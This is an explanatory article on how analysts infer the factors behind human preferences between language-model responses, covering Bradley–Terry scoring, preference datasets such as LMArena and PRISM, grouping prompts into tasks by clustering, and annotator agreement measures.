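# What lies behind human preferences between language model responses, and whether it varies by task

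## What a comparison records and what it means for a preference to have factors

Most prompts given to large language models have no answer key, so developers ask people which of two responses is better. A comparison consists of the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice. Developers use comparisons to rank models and to train them. For training, they often first build a reward model, a second model that learns from comparisons to give each response a score that predicts human choices.

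LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects comparisons from anyone who visits. The visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learns only afterwards which models wrote the answers.

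Suppose that answer A is short, correct and set out as a list, while answer B is long and friendly and contains a mistake. A person presses "A is better". The mistake may have decided it, or the person may have missed the mistake and simply disliked reading so much text. The record is the same in both cases. A factor is any quality on which two responses can differ and which may influence the choice, such as correctness, length, friendliness or layout. Some factors are latent, meaning that nobody recorded them and an analyst has to infer them from the choices, the texts or the ratings. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can accurately predict which response people will prefer without giving any insight into why, so it doesn't help with this.

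### From choices to scores

The usual way of turning choices into numbers is much older than chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, trace it to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment (1927) and to the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score r and makes the chance of a win depend on the gap between the two scores:

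P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any score gap r_A − r_B into P, the probability that A wins. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73.1% and a lead of two gives 88.1%. The gap is the log-odds that A wins, the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). Adding ten to both scores leaves P unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. A leaderboard assigns r to a model, averaging over whatever people happened to ask, whereas a reward model assigns r to a single response.

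The plain model has no room for ties. Petrova and her co-authors use an extension with a third outcome. If η is A's advantage over B and ν is a positive number that measures how readily people call a tie, then

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν) and P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

This matters more for some questions than for others. Their participants called a tie in 10% of verdicts on the overall winner and 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Movva and colleagues leave out ties when they estimate what people prefer. This is common practice, but it means the results describe only the pairs in which people preferred one response.

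### From one score to several factors

A single score ranks responses and explains nothing. To get at the reasons, write the score as a weighted sum of factors. Whatever the two responses share then cancels, and only the differences remain:

P(A preferred) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K)

Here d_k is how much more of factor k response A has than response B, and the factor weight w_k is the change in the log-odds that A wins when A gains one unit on that factor. Analysts can estimate the weights by regression once they have scores for the factors. The formula makes the strong assumption that the factors' effects add together, so warmth has the same value in a right answer as in a wrong one. That is probably false in some cases.

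The next step is to let the weights depend on the task, by which is meant the kind of thing the prompt asks for, such as debugging code or drafting a condolence note. A task is not a topic. A request to fix the booking page of a funeral home has a sad topic, but the task is debugging. With t for the task, each w_k becomes w_k,t, and the rest of the formula stays as it was. (People also differ from one another, and the weights could carry an index for the person as well.)

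In a hypothetical comparison, response A is one unit more concise than response B, but B is one unit warmer.

| Task | Weight on conciseness | Weight on warmth | Log-odds for A | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 66.8% |
| Condolence note | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 31.0% |
| Both, half and half | | | | 48.9% |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row will conclude, wrongly for both tasks, that people hardly care, or that a unit of conciseness matters about as much as a unit of warmth. The bottom row also changes with the mix of tasks, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. With four coding questions to every condolence note, A wins 59.7% of the time.

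Splitting the data by task solves this problem, but the choices still determine only the difference between the two weights, because the more concise response in every one of these pairs is also the less warm one. A win rate of 66.8% fits weights of 0.8 and 0.1, 0.7 and 0, or 1.7 and 1.0 equally well. To separate the two factors, the analyst needs other pairs, in which the responses differ in only one of them.

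### Three claims and a rival explanation

The claim that preferences have factors that "depend on the task" may mean any of three things. The first is that several factors matter, meaning that more than one weight differs from zero. This could be true even if the weights were the same for every prompt. The second is that the weights differ between tasks, as in the table, where warmth counts nine times as much in a condolence note as in a coding answer. The third is that some factors exist only in some tasks. For example, whether the program runs is a factor for code but is undefined for a condolence note. If analysts enter zero for both condolence notes in a comparison, the notes will not differ on that factor, so analysts cannot estimate its weight for that task from the data.

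*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides good evidence that several factors matter. It reanalyses PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100, and fits a weighted sum of text features to the ratings, comparing only responses to the same prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points, and the same increase in relevance to the prompt went with 3.69 more. Lists and headings went with 1.93 more points, and refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. These results alone do not show that any weight changes with the task.

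And a weight can seem to change when it has not. The rival explanation is that people weigh the factors identically everywhere, and that tasks differ only in how often the two responses differ on a factor. Movva and colleagues offer a convenient way to see where the two accounts part. They write the making of a dataset as a product of three distributions:

P(prompt) × P(two responses, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and both responses)

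Task-dependent weights belong to the last term. The rival explanation puts everything into the middle one.

Suppose warmth has a weight of 0.9 in both tasks. Coding responses differ in warmth by one unit in 5 pairs out of 100, and condolence notes do so in 60 out of 100, with A and B equally often the warmer one. Warmth can therefore affect twelve times as many choices between condolence notes, and counting the choices it helps to explain will make it look like a factor specific to condolence. Regression doesn't automatically prevent this mistake. Many analysts divide each factor by its standard deviation before fitting, and if they do so separately within each task, the same weight of 0.9 becomes about 0.20 for coding and 0.70 for condolence.

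The remedy is to separate a factor's strength from its frequency. Movva and colleagues report how much a feature changes the predicted win rate among pairs that differ on it, with length held constant, and how often the feature occurs. On LMArena, a refusal lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points and occurs in 16% of pairs, while headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19 points and occur in 45%.

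Chen and colleagues measured each feature in the same unit across all conversations, so a difference in how often a feature occurs would not by itself change its weight, at least if each feature's effect is linear. They still found that the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects, and the weight on relevance was 1.43 points lower. Because a controversial subject is closer to a topic than to a task, this suggests that weights vary with context but leaves open whether they vary by task.

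### Measurable and expressed preferences

If the paired responses never differ on a factor, no number of raters can reveal a preference about it. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, which are differences that occur between the paired responses, from expressed preferences, which are differences that predict which response the raters chose. When a preference is measurable but not expressed, the raters may be indifferent, or opposite weights may have cancelled out, as in the invented example. When it isn't measurable, the data provide no evidence either way, so we can't conclude that the raters are indifferent.

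Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model used to generate replies for the dataset writes only secular ones, nobody gets to choose between the two.

They also ran an experiment on this. Instead of people they had a language model do the choosing, with orders to favour one kind of value, for instance traditional over secular ones, so that they knew the preference behind the choices in advance. Then they trained a model on those choices and checked whether it had picked the preference up. With PRISM's original responses, which 21 models had written independently, the trained model gave the more traditional answer in 52.9% of contests with its untrained version, hardly better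 than a coin toss. With responses from a single model under instruction to write four that "represent diverse values", the figure was 81.6%. The prompts and the chooser were the same in both runs. (These figures are for the larger of two models and one of four training methods; the size of the gap varied across the others.)

Analysts can also make a preference unmeasurable by filtering the data. Before their analysis, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. That suits a study of subjective taste, but readers can learn little from it about how much correctness matters to people who ask for code.

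An expressed preference need not be a cause of people's choices or a value that anyone holds. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasis on sustainability is associated with a 34-point lower win rate. Three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The same emphasis might well win votes if the user had asked about sustainability.

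### Who chose, between what, and under which instruction

Preferences sometimes reverse from one dataset to the next. Movva and colleagues found that a flippant joke improves a response's chances of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but harms them in HH-RLHF. The difference in tasks could explain this reversal, but so could differences in the responses, the people choosing between them, or the instructions those people were given.

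On LMArena, self-selected visitors vote on responses from two models that the site picks, and they decide for themselves what "better" means. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported over 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with models about anything they liked, their values, or something controversial. Participants saw up to four responses to their opening prompt and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a response good. Comparisons have to be derived from these ratings. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from influencing the ratings, but length was still the strongest feature in the reanalysis by Chen and colleagues.

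HH-RLHF, a dataset from 2022, was used to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless, a narrower aim than finding out what people like. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in it, all in English, from 115 annotators. The release doesn't identify who made which choice, so nobody can use it to separate differences between people from differences between tasks.

Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset in response to their own experiment. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, an annotator picked one of four responses from the same model, which wrote most of them under an instruction to represent diverse values. Under the guidelines, annotators were to rely solely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value.

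The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs comments from Reddit and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. The voters did not set out to contribute to a dataset. They were not asked to compare the two comments, and may not have read both.

HUMAINE, run by Petrova and her co-authors at the recruitment company Prolific, asks members of the public in Britain and the United States to compare models. Participants choose a subject and send the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then pick the better model or declare a tie on five questions: task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, trust and safety, and the overall winner. By June 2026, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the current run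 covered 51 models and 23,707 people, with 50,769 votes that named a winner.

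## Grouping prompts into tasks

Measuring how factor weights vary by task requires a task label for every prompt. The easiest label to get is the dataset that a comparison came from. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) uses eight preference datasets from different domains, so each comparison already has a domain label. Nobody has to classify the prompts, which rules out labelling errors. But two datasets can disagree for reasons other than the task, as with the flippant jokes on Reddit and in HH-RLHF. Dataset labels work best when the same kind of people, under the same instructions, judged responses from the same models in every domain.

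### A list of tasks written in advance

A second option is a fixed taxonomy, a list of tasks written in advance. An LLM annotator (a language model that labels or scores text) matches each prompt to a task on the list. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, used Llama 3-70b to sort prompts into an existing list. Llama 3's win rate was high for brainstorming and writing and low for mathematics and translation. The categories in a fixed list mean the same thing in every dataset, and a prompt's label doesn't depend on which other prompts are in the data. However, a fixed list works badly for requests that its writer didn't foresee.

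How prompts are grouped depends largely on how the tasks are defined. LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, uses a checklist for most of its categories. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* counts a request to find the derivative of a given function as mathematics, but not "Explain what a derivative is", which is a different task on the same topic. It counts a humorously sarcastic thank-you email as creative writing, but not an ordinary one.

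Arena tests its annotators on a few thousand comparisons that stronger models have already labelled. For creative writing, Llama-3.1-70B matched the reference labels on 96.1% of prompts. It found 96.6% of the prompts that the reference labelled as creative (its recall), but only 66.7% of the prompts it marked as creative had that reference label (its precision). These figures imply that about 7.5% of the sample was creative writing. Accuracy is a poor guide for tasks this rare, because an annotator that always answered "no" would have been right 92.5% of the time.

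Low precision also pulls a task's estimated weights toward those of other tasks. Suppose warmth has a weight of 0.9 in creative writing and 0.1 elsewhere. If a third of the comparisons labeled "creative writing" belong elsewhere, the estimated weight will be about 0.6.

Switching annotators can change the size of a category. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows a sharp fall in "instruction following" prompts, and LMArena traces most of it to a switch from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V3 as the annotator. Precision rose from 56.6% to 88.6%, and recall fell from 88.6% to 69.8%. For every 100 prompts that belonged in the category, the old annotator marked about 157 and the new one about 79, so the category would have halved even if users' prompts had stayed the same. The reference labels also came from language models, with a prompt counted as belonging if at least two of four large models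 put it in the category. An analyst who wants to know whether people would agree has to label a few hundred prompts by hand.

### Letting a model write the list

A language model can also make the list from the data. Calderon and colleagues took a random 10% of the prompts in each domain and asked a model to name each prompt's tasks and subdomains. They kept the ten most frequent and had the model label every prompt with one or more of them. The tasks included summarization, explanation and advice.

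Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o label the topic of each conversation without a preset list, which produced 3,012 different topics. They then gave it random batches of these labels and asked for consistent names, repeating this until every label had been assigned to a topic. That left 74 topics, of which 21 each covered at least 1% of the data.

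An advantage of this approach is that the analyst can tell the model to name the task and ignore the topic. Vodrahalli and colleagues, who had a different aim, asked GPT-4o to name the topics and explain the person's choice in the same request. In a test of whether weights vary by task, the annotator should see only the prompt, because knowing the person's choice could influence the label. Repeating the merging with the batches in a different order would also show whether it produces the same groups.

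### Clustering the prompts

Clustering doesn't require any list. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An algorithm then searches for groups of nearby vectors. With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Place k centres, for instance on k randomly chosen prompts.
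2. Assign every prompt to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the prompts assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no prompt changes cluster.

The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of prompt i, c(i) is its cluster and μ_c(i) is the centre of that cluster. No round can increase J, but the procedure may stop at a poor solution, so analysts run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest J.

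k-means forces every prompt into a cluster, including prompts that resemble nothing else. HDBSCAN, a density-based method, does not. Imagine linking any two prompts that lie closer together than some threshold. With a high threshold everything hangs together, and as the threshold falls, groups break apart and isolated prompts drop out. Roughly speaking, HDBSCAN keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of thresholds and marks the rest as outliers. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of k.

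LMArena's topic clustering uses HDBSCAN. In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang embedded about 52,000 English prompts from the summer of 2024 and compressed the embeddings with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours close together in fewer dimensions. They ran HDBSCAN with a minimum of 20 prompts per cluster, and GPT-4o named each cluster after reading 20 typical prompts. A second round of clustering, on the names and descriptions, merged narrow clusters into broad ones such as "Tech Programming" and "Creative Writing". Tang and colleagues also assigned the outliers to clusters, which gives every prompt a label but gives up HDBSCAN's advantage of leaving out prompts that don't fit any cluster.

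### Topic against task

The main problem with clustering is that prompts about the same topic tend to have similar embeddings, even when they ask for different tasks. For example, "write a poem about Python" can be close to "debug this Python script". Suppose we cluster these two prompts with "write a poem about gardening" and "find the mistake in this planting plan", and that a change of topic moves an embedding by 2 units while a change of task moves it by 1, at right angles. The sum of squared distances to the cluster centres, J, is 1 if k-means splits the prompts by topic and 4 if it splits them by task. A run that starts with its centres on the two Python prompts will end with the split by task, but an analyst who tries many starting points and keeps the result with the lowest J will discard that run.

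LMArena's clusters show signs of this. "GPU and CPU Performance and Comparison" falls under Tech Programming, although comparing processors isn't programming. "Genshin Impact Parody Adventures", a cluster named partly after a video game, falls under Creative Writing. Some clusters seem to group prompts by task, some by topic, and many by both.

Grouping prompts by topic can hide a real difference in preferences between tasks. For example, a Python cluster that contains both poems and debugging will average the weights for the two tasks. Grouping by topic can also lead an analyst to report a difference in weights between two topics as a difference between tasks.

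One way to group prompts by task rather than topic is to have a language model rewrite each prompt as an instruction without its subject ("write a poem", "find and fix an error") and then cluster the instructions. Analysts can test this or any other method on a few dozen pairs of prompts with the same task but different topics, and as many with the same topic but different tasks. The two prompts in a pair should get the same label only if they share a task.

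### Clustering the responses instead

A label based on the prompt can't be a result of the responses or of the choice between them, because the prompt is written first. Clusters of responses show how the models handled the request, such as whether they refused, wrote code, gave a list or offered sympathy. They can also show that a prompt is ambiguous, for instance when half the responses to "my father died last week" offer comfort and the other half explain how to register a death.

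Response clusters depend on where the responses came from. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's paired responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, whereas those in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. An analyst who clustered the responses could mistake this difference between the datasets' responses for a difference in tasks.

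Arena's coding category has a related weakness. Arena assigns it using rules that search for code blocks in the prompt and the responses, and for the names of programming languages. A question about renaming a thousand files might count as coding if a model answers with a script, but not if both models explain which menu to open. A study that used this category to test whether people prefer scripts in coding tasks would therefore miss some of the cases without scripts. A poem about Python could also be counted as coding because it names a language.

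Movva and colleagues report that embedding the prompt together with the response predicts people's choices no better than embedding the response alone. They suggest that responses often imply what the prompt asked for. The result is weak evidence against weights that vary by task, because they had removed mathematics and coding questions, and because a model with one fixed set of weights can't make much use of the prompt, which is the same for both responses.

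### How many clusters, and how stable

Analysts can't choose k by minimising J, because the lowest possible J keeps falling as k rises and reaches zero when every prompt has its own cluster. A common alternative is the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance to the other prompts in its cluster, a, with its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, b. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and analysts choose the k with the highest average score. But the score is higher when the embeddings form clearly separated clusters, so this method may well group prompts by topic rather than task.

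The number of comparisons limits how finely prompts can be grouped. With 20 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 takes about 400 comparisons. In LMSYS's analysis, Llama 3 had its highest win rate in data processing, but that category had only 19 examples, and LMSYS rightly called the result inconclusive. Estimating weights for several factors takes even more data.

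To test stability, draw two random samples of, say, 80% of the prompts, cluster each from scratch and compare the results for the prompts that are in both. The cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison has to use pairs of prompts. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two clusterings agree, either by putting both prompts together or by keeping them apart. Some agreement arises by chance, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

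ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that both clusterings put in the same cluster, E is the value of T expected by chance, and M is the number of pairs that a clustering puts in the same cluster, averaged over the two clusterings.

Suppose the first clustering of six prompts is {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and the second is {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Of the 15 pairs of prompts, the first clustering puts 6 in the same cluster and the second puts 7, and 4 pairs are together in both. Another 6 are apart in both, so the Rand index is (4 + 6) / 15 = 0.67. By chance we would expect 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs to be together in both, and M, the average of 6 and 7, is 6.5. The ARI is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for random ones.

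Analysts should repeat this many times for each k and look at the spread. With HDBSCAN, they should avoid treating all outliers as one cluster, because that would distort the index.

Resampling doesn't test whether the clusters depend on the choice of embedding model. Tang and colleagues clustered a sample of 10,000 prompts with two embedding models, and the results were "noticeably different". One produced a separate category for prompts about AI, and the other merged them into a large Tech Programming category. They conclude that the choice between the two comes down to human preference. A better approach here is to estimate the factor weights under both clusterings and distrust any difference between tasks that appears in only one. Even a stable clustering may group prompts by topic rather than by task.

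### Groups formed from the weights themselves

If we group prompts by what people seem to care about instead of by their text, we can create differences between tasks that aren't real. For example, if prompts with a high estimated weight on warmth form one task and the rest form another, the two tasks will differ in their estimated weight on warmth even if the true weight is the same for every prompt.

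Suppose an analyst has 40 small sets of prompts with 100 comparisons each, and one response in every comparison is one unit warmer than the other. The true weight on warmth is 0.5 in every set, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. If the analyst puts the 20 sets with the highest estimates in one group and the other 20 in a second, the groups' average estimates will differ by about 0.33. This difference comes entirely from sorting the sets by noise, yet in an ordinary significance test on the same 4,000 comparisons it will be roughly five standard errors.

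With new comparisons from the same 40 sets, the expected difference is zero. The analyst must therefore form the groups using one part of the data and test for differences using another. This also applies to mixture models that sort prompts into groups while estimating the weights. Labels based only on the prompts avoid the problem, unless the analyst tries many groupings and reports the one with the largest differences.

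### LMArena's categories and what their rankings can show

On Arena, a message can have several category tags or none. Each category's leaderboard applies the overall leaderboard's ranking method to the conversations in that category. The shares below come from LMArena's data for mid-2025 and add up to 134% because the categories overlap.

| Category | Share of prompts | What it groups by |
|---|---|---|
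| Hard prompts | 37.3% | Difficulty: a score of 6 or more on criteria such as complexity and domain knowledge |
| Coding | 25.8% | Code and programming terms |
| Instruction following | 21.0% | Detailed requirements for the answer |
| Multi-turn | 17.8% | More than one exchange |
| Long queries | 13.5% | More than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Creative writing | 11.7% | Originality and expression |
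| Mathematics | 6.9% | Calculation or deduction |

Only some of these categories are tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records later changes. In October 2025 Arena tightened its coding rules, which had let in things that only looked like code, and applied the new rules to old data. In November it added an Expert category, for the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and specificity, and eight occupational categories, including Legal & Government and Medicine & Healthcare. An occupation is closer to a topic than to a task, since a doctor may want a diagnosis checked or a letter drafted.

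Some changes in model rank between categories are little evidence that people want different things in each, because the models' scores are so close. On the Software & IT leaderboard of 22 November 2026, only 22 points separated first place from fifteenth (Arena, 2026), which means the leader would be expected to beat the fifteenth-place model about 53% of the time.

Other differences are much too large to dismiss. In Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 are almost level on general prompts, with 1,460 and 1,465 points, but 105 points apart on expert prompts, with 1,545 and 1,440. Arena's explanation is that experts have higher standards. The models' abilities could explain it equally well. In the additive model, the gap between two models in task t is

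gap_t = Σₖ w_k,t · D_k,t

where D_k,t is the first model's average lead on factor k in that task. A gap of 105 points is about 0.6 in log-odds. Suppose that only correctness matters. Perhaps its weight is 2 everywhere, and Claude's lead in correctness grows from 0 on general prompts to 0.3 on expert ones. Or perhaps the lead is 0.3 everywhere, and the weight grows from 0 to 2. Both accounts give a gap of 0 on general prompts and 0.6 on expert ones, so the rankings can't distinguish between them. The people who write expert prompts may also differ from other users.

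Another result in the same analysis fits the ability account, in which hard questions expose differences in skill. Models that reason at length before answering had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models had a median loss of 9. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, gaining more without extended reasoning (85 points) than with it (52).

Model rankings can stay the same across tasks even when people's reasons for their preferences change. A model that is best on every factor will come first however people weight the factors. Arena found fairly high correlations between its category rankings, but the weights could still differ greatly between categories if the same models tend to be good at everything.

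To learn whether people's reasons for preferring a response vary by task, we need to measure how each factor affects votes within each category. In August 2025, Arena noticed that response style affected votes differently in its search arena than in ordinary chat, and it stopped adjusting the search ranking for style by default while it studied the matter. This is more direct evidence about how much voters weigh style in each category than any change in models' ranks between categories, although the responses and perhaps the voters also differed.

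## Scoring responses on a list of named factors

To measure how much a quality such as correctness matters to people, an analyst can score every response on it and check whether the scores predict people's choices. To choose which qualities to score, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, started with reasons that crowdworkers and experts had given for their ratings in earlier research. They dropped the ones that seemed too subjective, such as ease of understanding, and added problems that matter to users in practice, such as refusals. The final list had ten types of error.

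Each factor then needs a definition that two people working separately would apply in the same way. To assess factuality, Hosking and colleagues ask, "Is the response factually incorrect (regardless of what the request said)?" The words in brackets distinguish factuality from inconsistency, their term for a response that misreports what was in the request.

Next, someone scores both responses on every factor, preferably without knowing which one won. A program can count words, but a person or a language model has to judge warmth. The analyst subtracts B's scores from A's and uses logistic regression to fit a weight for each difference. The regression normally has no constant term, because swapping the labels A and B should turn a 60% chance that A wins into a 40% chance. If A always appeared on the left, though, a constant would measure a preference for the left-hand response.

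In Prolific's example, based on 49,383 HUMAINE votes, a lead of one standard deviation in achieving the user's goal multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.49. The factor's weight is the natural logarithm of 1.49, which is 0.40. If the responses are otherwise equal, this lead raises the win rate from 50% to 60%. If other factors already give the response an 80% chance of winning, the same lead raises it only to 86%.

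Counting how often the response with more of a factor wins can give a different result from a regression. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which studies language models' own choices between things such as names and numbers, finds differences in both directions. Other preferences add noise to a raw win rate and pull it towards 50%. A regression removes some of that noise, but it can also shift weight between closely correlated features.

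### People or language models as scorers

People are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark each error as present or absent, and collected five sets of labels for 200 pairs of responses to see how well they matched. Raw agreement is as misleading for rare errors as accuracy is for rare tasks, so most measures subtract the agreement expected by chance:

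agreement beyond chance = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators look for refusals in 100 responses. Both mark the same 2, each marks 3 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 92, so they agree on 94%. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure, sets p_e to the agreement two people would reach by each marking 5% of responses at random. This is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. Gwet's AC1 sets p_e to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share marked. This is 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.93 for the same labels. The counts are worth asking for too, because here the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 8 responses that either of them marked.

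Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with AC1 and got 0.94 for refusal but 0.64 for factuality, which takes far more effort to check. Random error in a factor's scores shrinks its estimated weight to roughly the true weight times the share of variance in the score differences that is real. If 60% of the variance is real, a true weight of 1 will look like 0.6. Less reliable labels may therefore partly explain why factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did in their study. An annotator that judges correctness better in code than in history would likewise make correctness look more important in coding tasks.

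People also make systematic errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and annotated 300 examples per error type themselves as a reference. Crowdworkers missed factual errors more often when the response was assertive. An error that nobody notices can't change a choice, so crowdworkers' scores may explain choices better than expert scores. But to find out whether people reward responses for being true, the analyst needs the expert scores.

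LLM annotators make it possible to score every response in a large dataset. Researchers usually test them by having people score a sample and checking whether the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. If agreement is measured by correlation, the test can miss differences in how harshly models score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Replacing a model with a newer version changed the scores by up to 133 points.

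Comparisons are fairly well protected against this. If a model takes 100 points off every response, the difference between two responses' scores stays the same, as long as the same version of the model scores both. Averaging several scores for each response doesn't solve the problem. Sunkavalli found that it made scores more stable but not more accurate.

Another test is to compare the model's scores with people's choices directly. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose between two conversations that a language model had scored for empathy. The odds that a person chose the higher-scoring conversation rose by about 15% for each extra point of difference between the scores. This supports the overall score, but it doesn't show that the model can distinguish between the components of empathy.

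### The early studies

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied 5,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts from a dataset released by OpenAI, along with 2,058 more Reddit pairs and 1,254 news pairs that they built from the dataset's ratings. They turned every factor into labels that a summary either has or lacks, such as "no invented facts" or "among the longest quarter". GPT-4 split each summary into single facts and checked them against the original text. By the researchers' own count, it split 43 of 50 summaries correctly, and it was 89% accurate at spotting invented facts and 83% accurate at judging whether a fact was relevant.

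Hu and colleagues ran a tournament between the labels instead of a regression on score differences. If a fluent, long summary beats a clear, short one, "fluent" and "long" each score a win over "clear" and over "short". A Bradley–Terry model then estimates each label's strength from these wins. But a label can win because of the labels that appear with it. In this example, "long" gets as much credit as "fluent" even if the rater cared only about fluency. Hu and colleagues added random labels as a check, and none ended up near the top or the bottom. This check can't detect the problem, because random labels aren't correlated with anything that matters.

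For Reddit posts, the strongest label was having the same purpose as the post (0.074) and the weakest was containing many invented facts (0.007). These strengths imply that the first would beat the second 92% of the time. Having no invented facts ranked only seventh. Raters of news summaries favoured long and comprehensive ones, whereas on Reddit extreme length ranked eighth. Irrelevant content hurt Reddit summaries but hardly mattered for news. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because facts in the news summaries were usually relevant. If so, the pairs seldom differed on this factor, and the data are weak evidence of its weight. The task was summarisation in both cases, so these differences are between kinds of source text.

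A year later, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared three tasks with a method they call PROFILE. They drew up 13 factors and picked a scoring method for each. Programs counted words, a trained metric rated fluency and coherence, and GPT-4o judged the rest. The score for a factor is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs in which the preferred response has more of the factor, D is the number in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. Without ties, a score of 0.596 means the response with more of the factor won about 80% of the time.

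| Task | Who chose | What people favoured most |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Raters for OpenAI | Same intent as the post (0.596), same level of formality (0.594) |
| Helpful responses to academics' questions on Reddit | Reddit voters | Answering the core question (0.248), extra helpful information (0.193) |
| Answering questions from documents | Raters for OpenAI, judging accuracy and usefulness | Answering the core question, no invented facts |

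The rankings differ by task, which could be because people weigh the factors differently, but the people, responses and instructions also differ. Raters whose instructions mention accuracy may well penalise invented facts for that reason. Upvotes are also a noisy record of preference, which would lower every score in the middle row even if Reddit readers cared just as strongly about the factors. Oh and colleagues interpret those low scores as a sign that no single factor dominates. The lists of factors differ too, since agreement with a source text applies only when there is one. This is good evidence for the more modest claim that some factors exist only in some tasks.

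Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, broke pairwise choices down into 29 defined properties. According to Petrova and colleagues, people put more weight on whether a response agreed with their stance and were less sensitive to errors, while advanced language models emphasised correctness and harmlessness. This comparison between people and models leaves open whether people's weights change with the task. The difference is a good reason to use language models only to score the properties and to leave the choice to people.

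*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because it estimates the same weight for different types of conversation in one dataset. In predicting whether a response got the highest score, reasoning and nuance had a weight of 1.04 across all conversations and 0.77 in the "unguided" ones. The uncertainty intervals overlap (0.89 to 1.19 and 0.55 to 0.99), and the total includes the unguided conversations, so this is at most weak evidence that the weight varies by type of conversation.

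### Longer lists and weak features

By 2026, LLM annotators and specialised classifiers had made much longer lists practical. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) scored 84 features of each response in PRISM and Community Alignment, including 28 for emotion and 23 for what a response does in the dialogue. They used the differences in these features between preferred and rejected responses to explain how well reward models predicted each human choice. This is a different question from what people prefer. A feature can matter in their analysis because the reward model relies on it too much, as they found for length.

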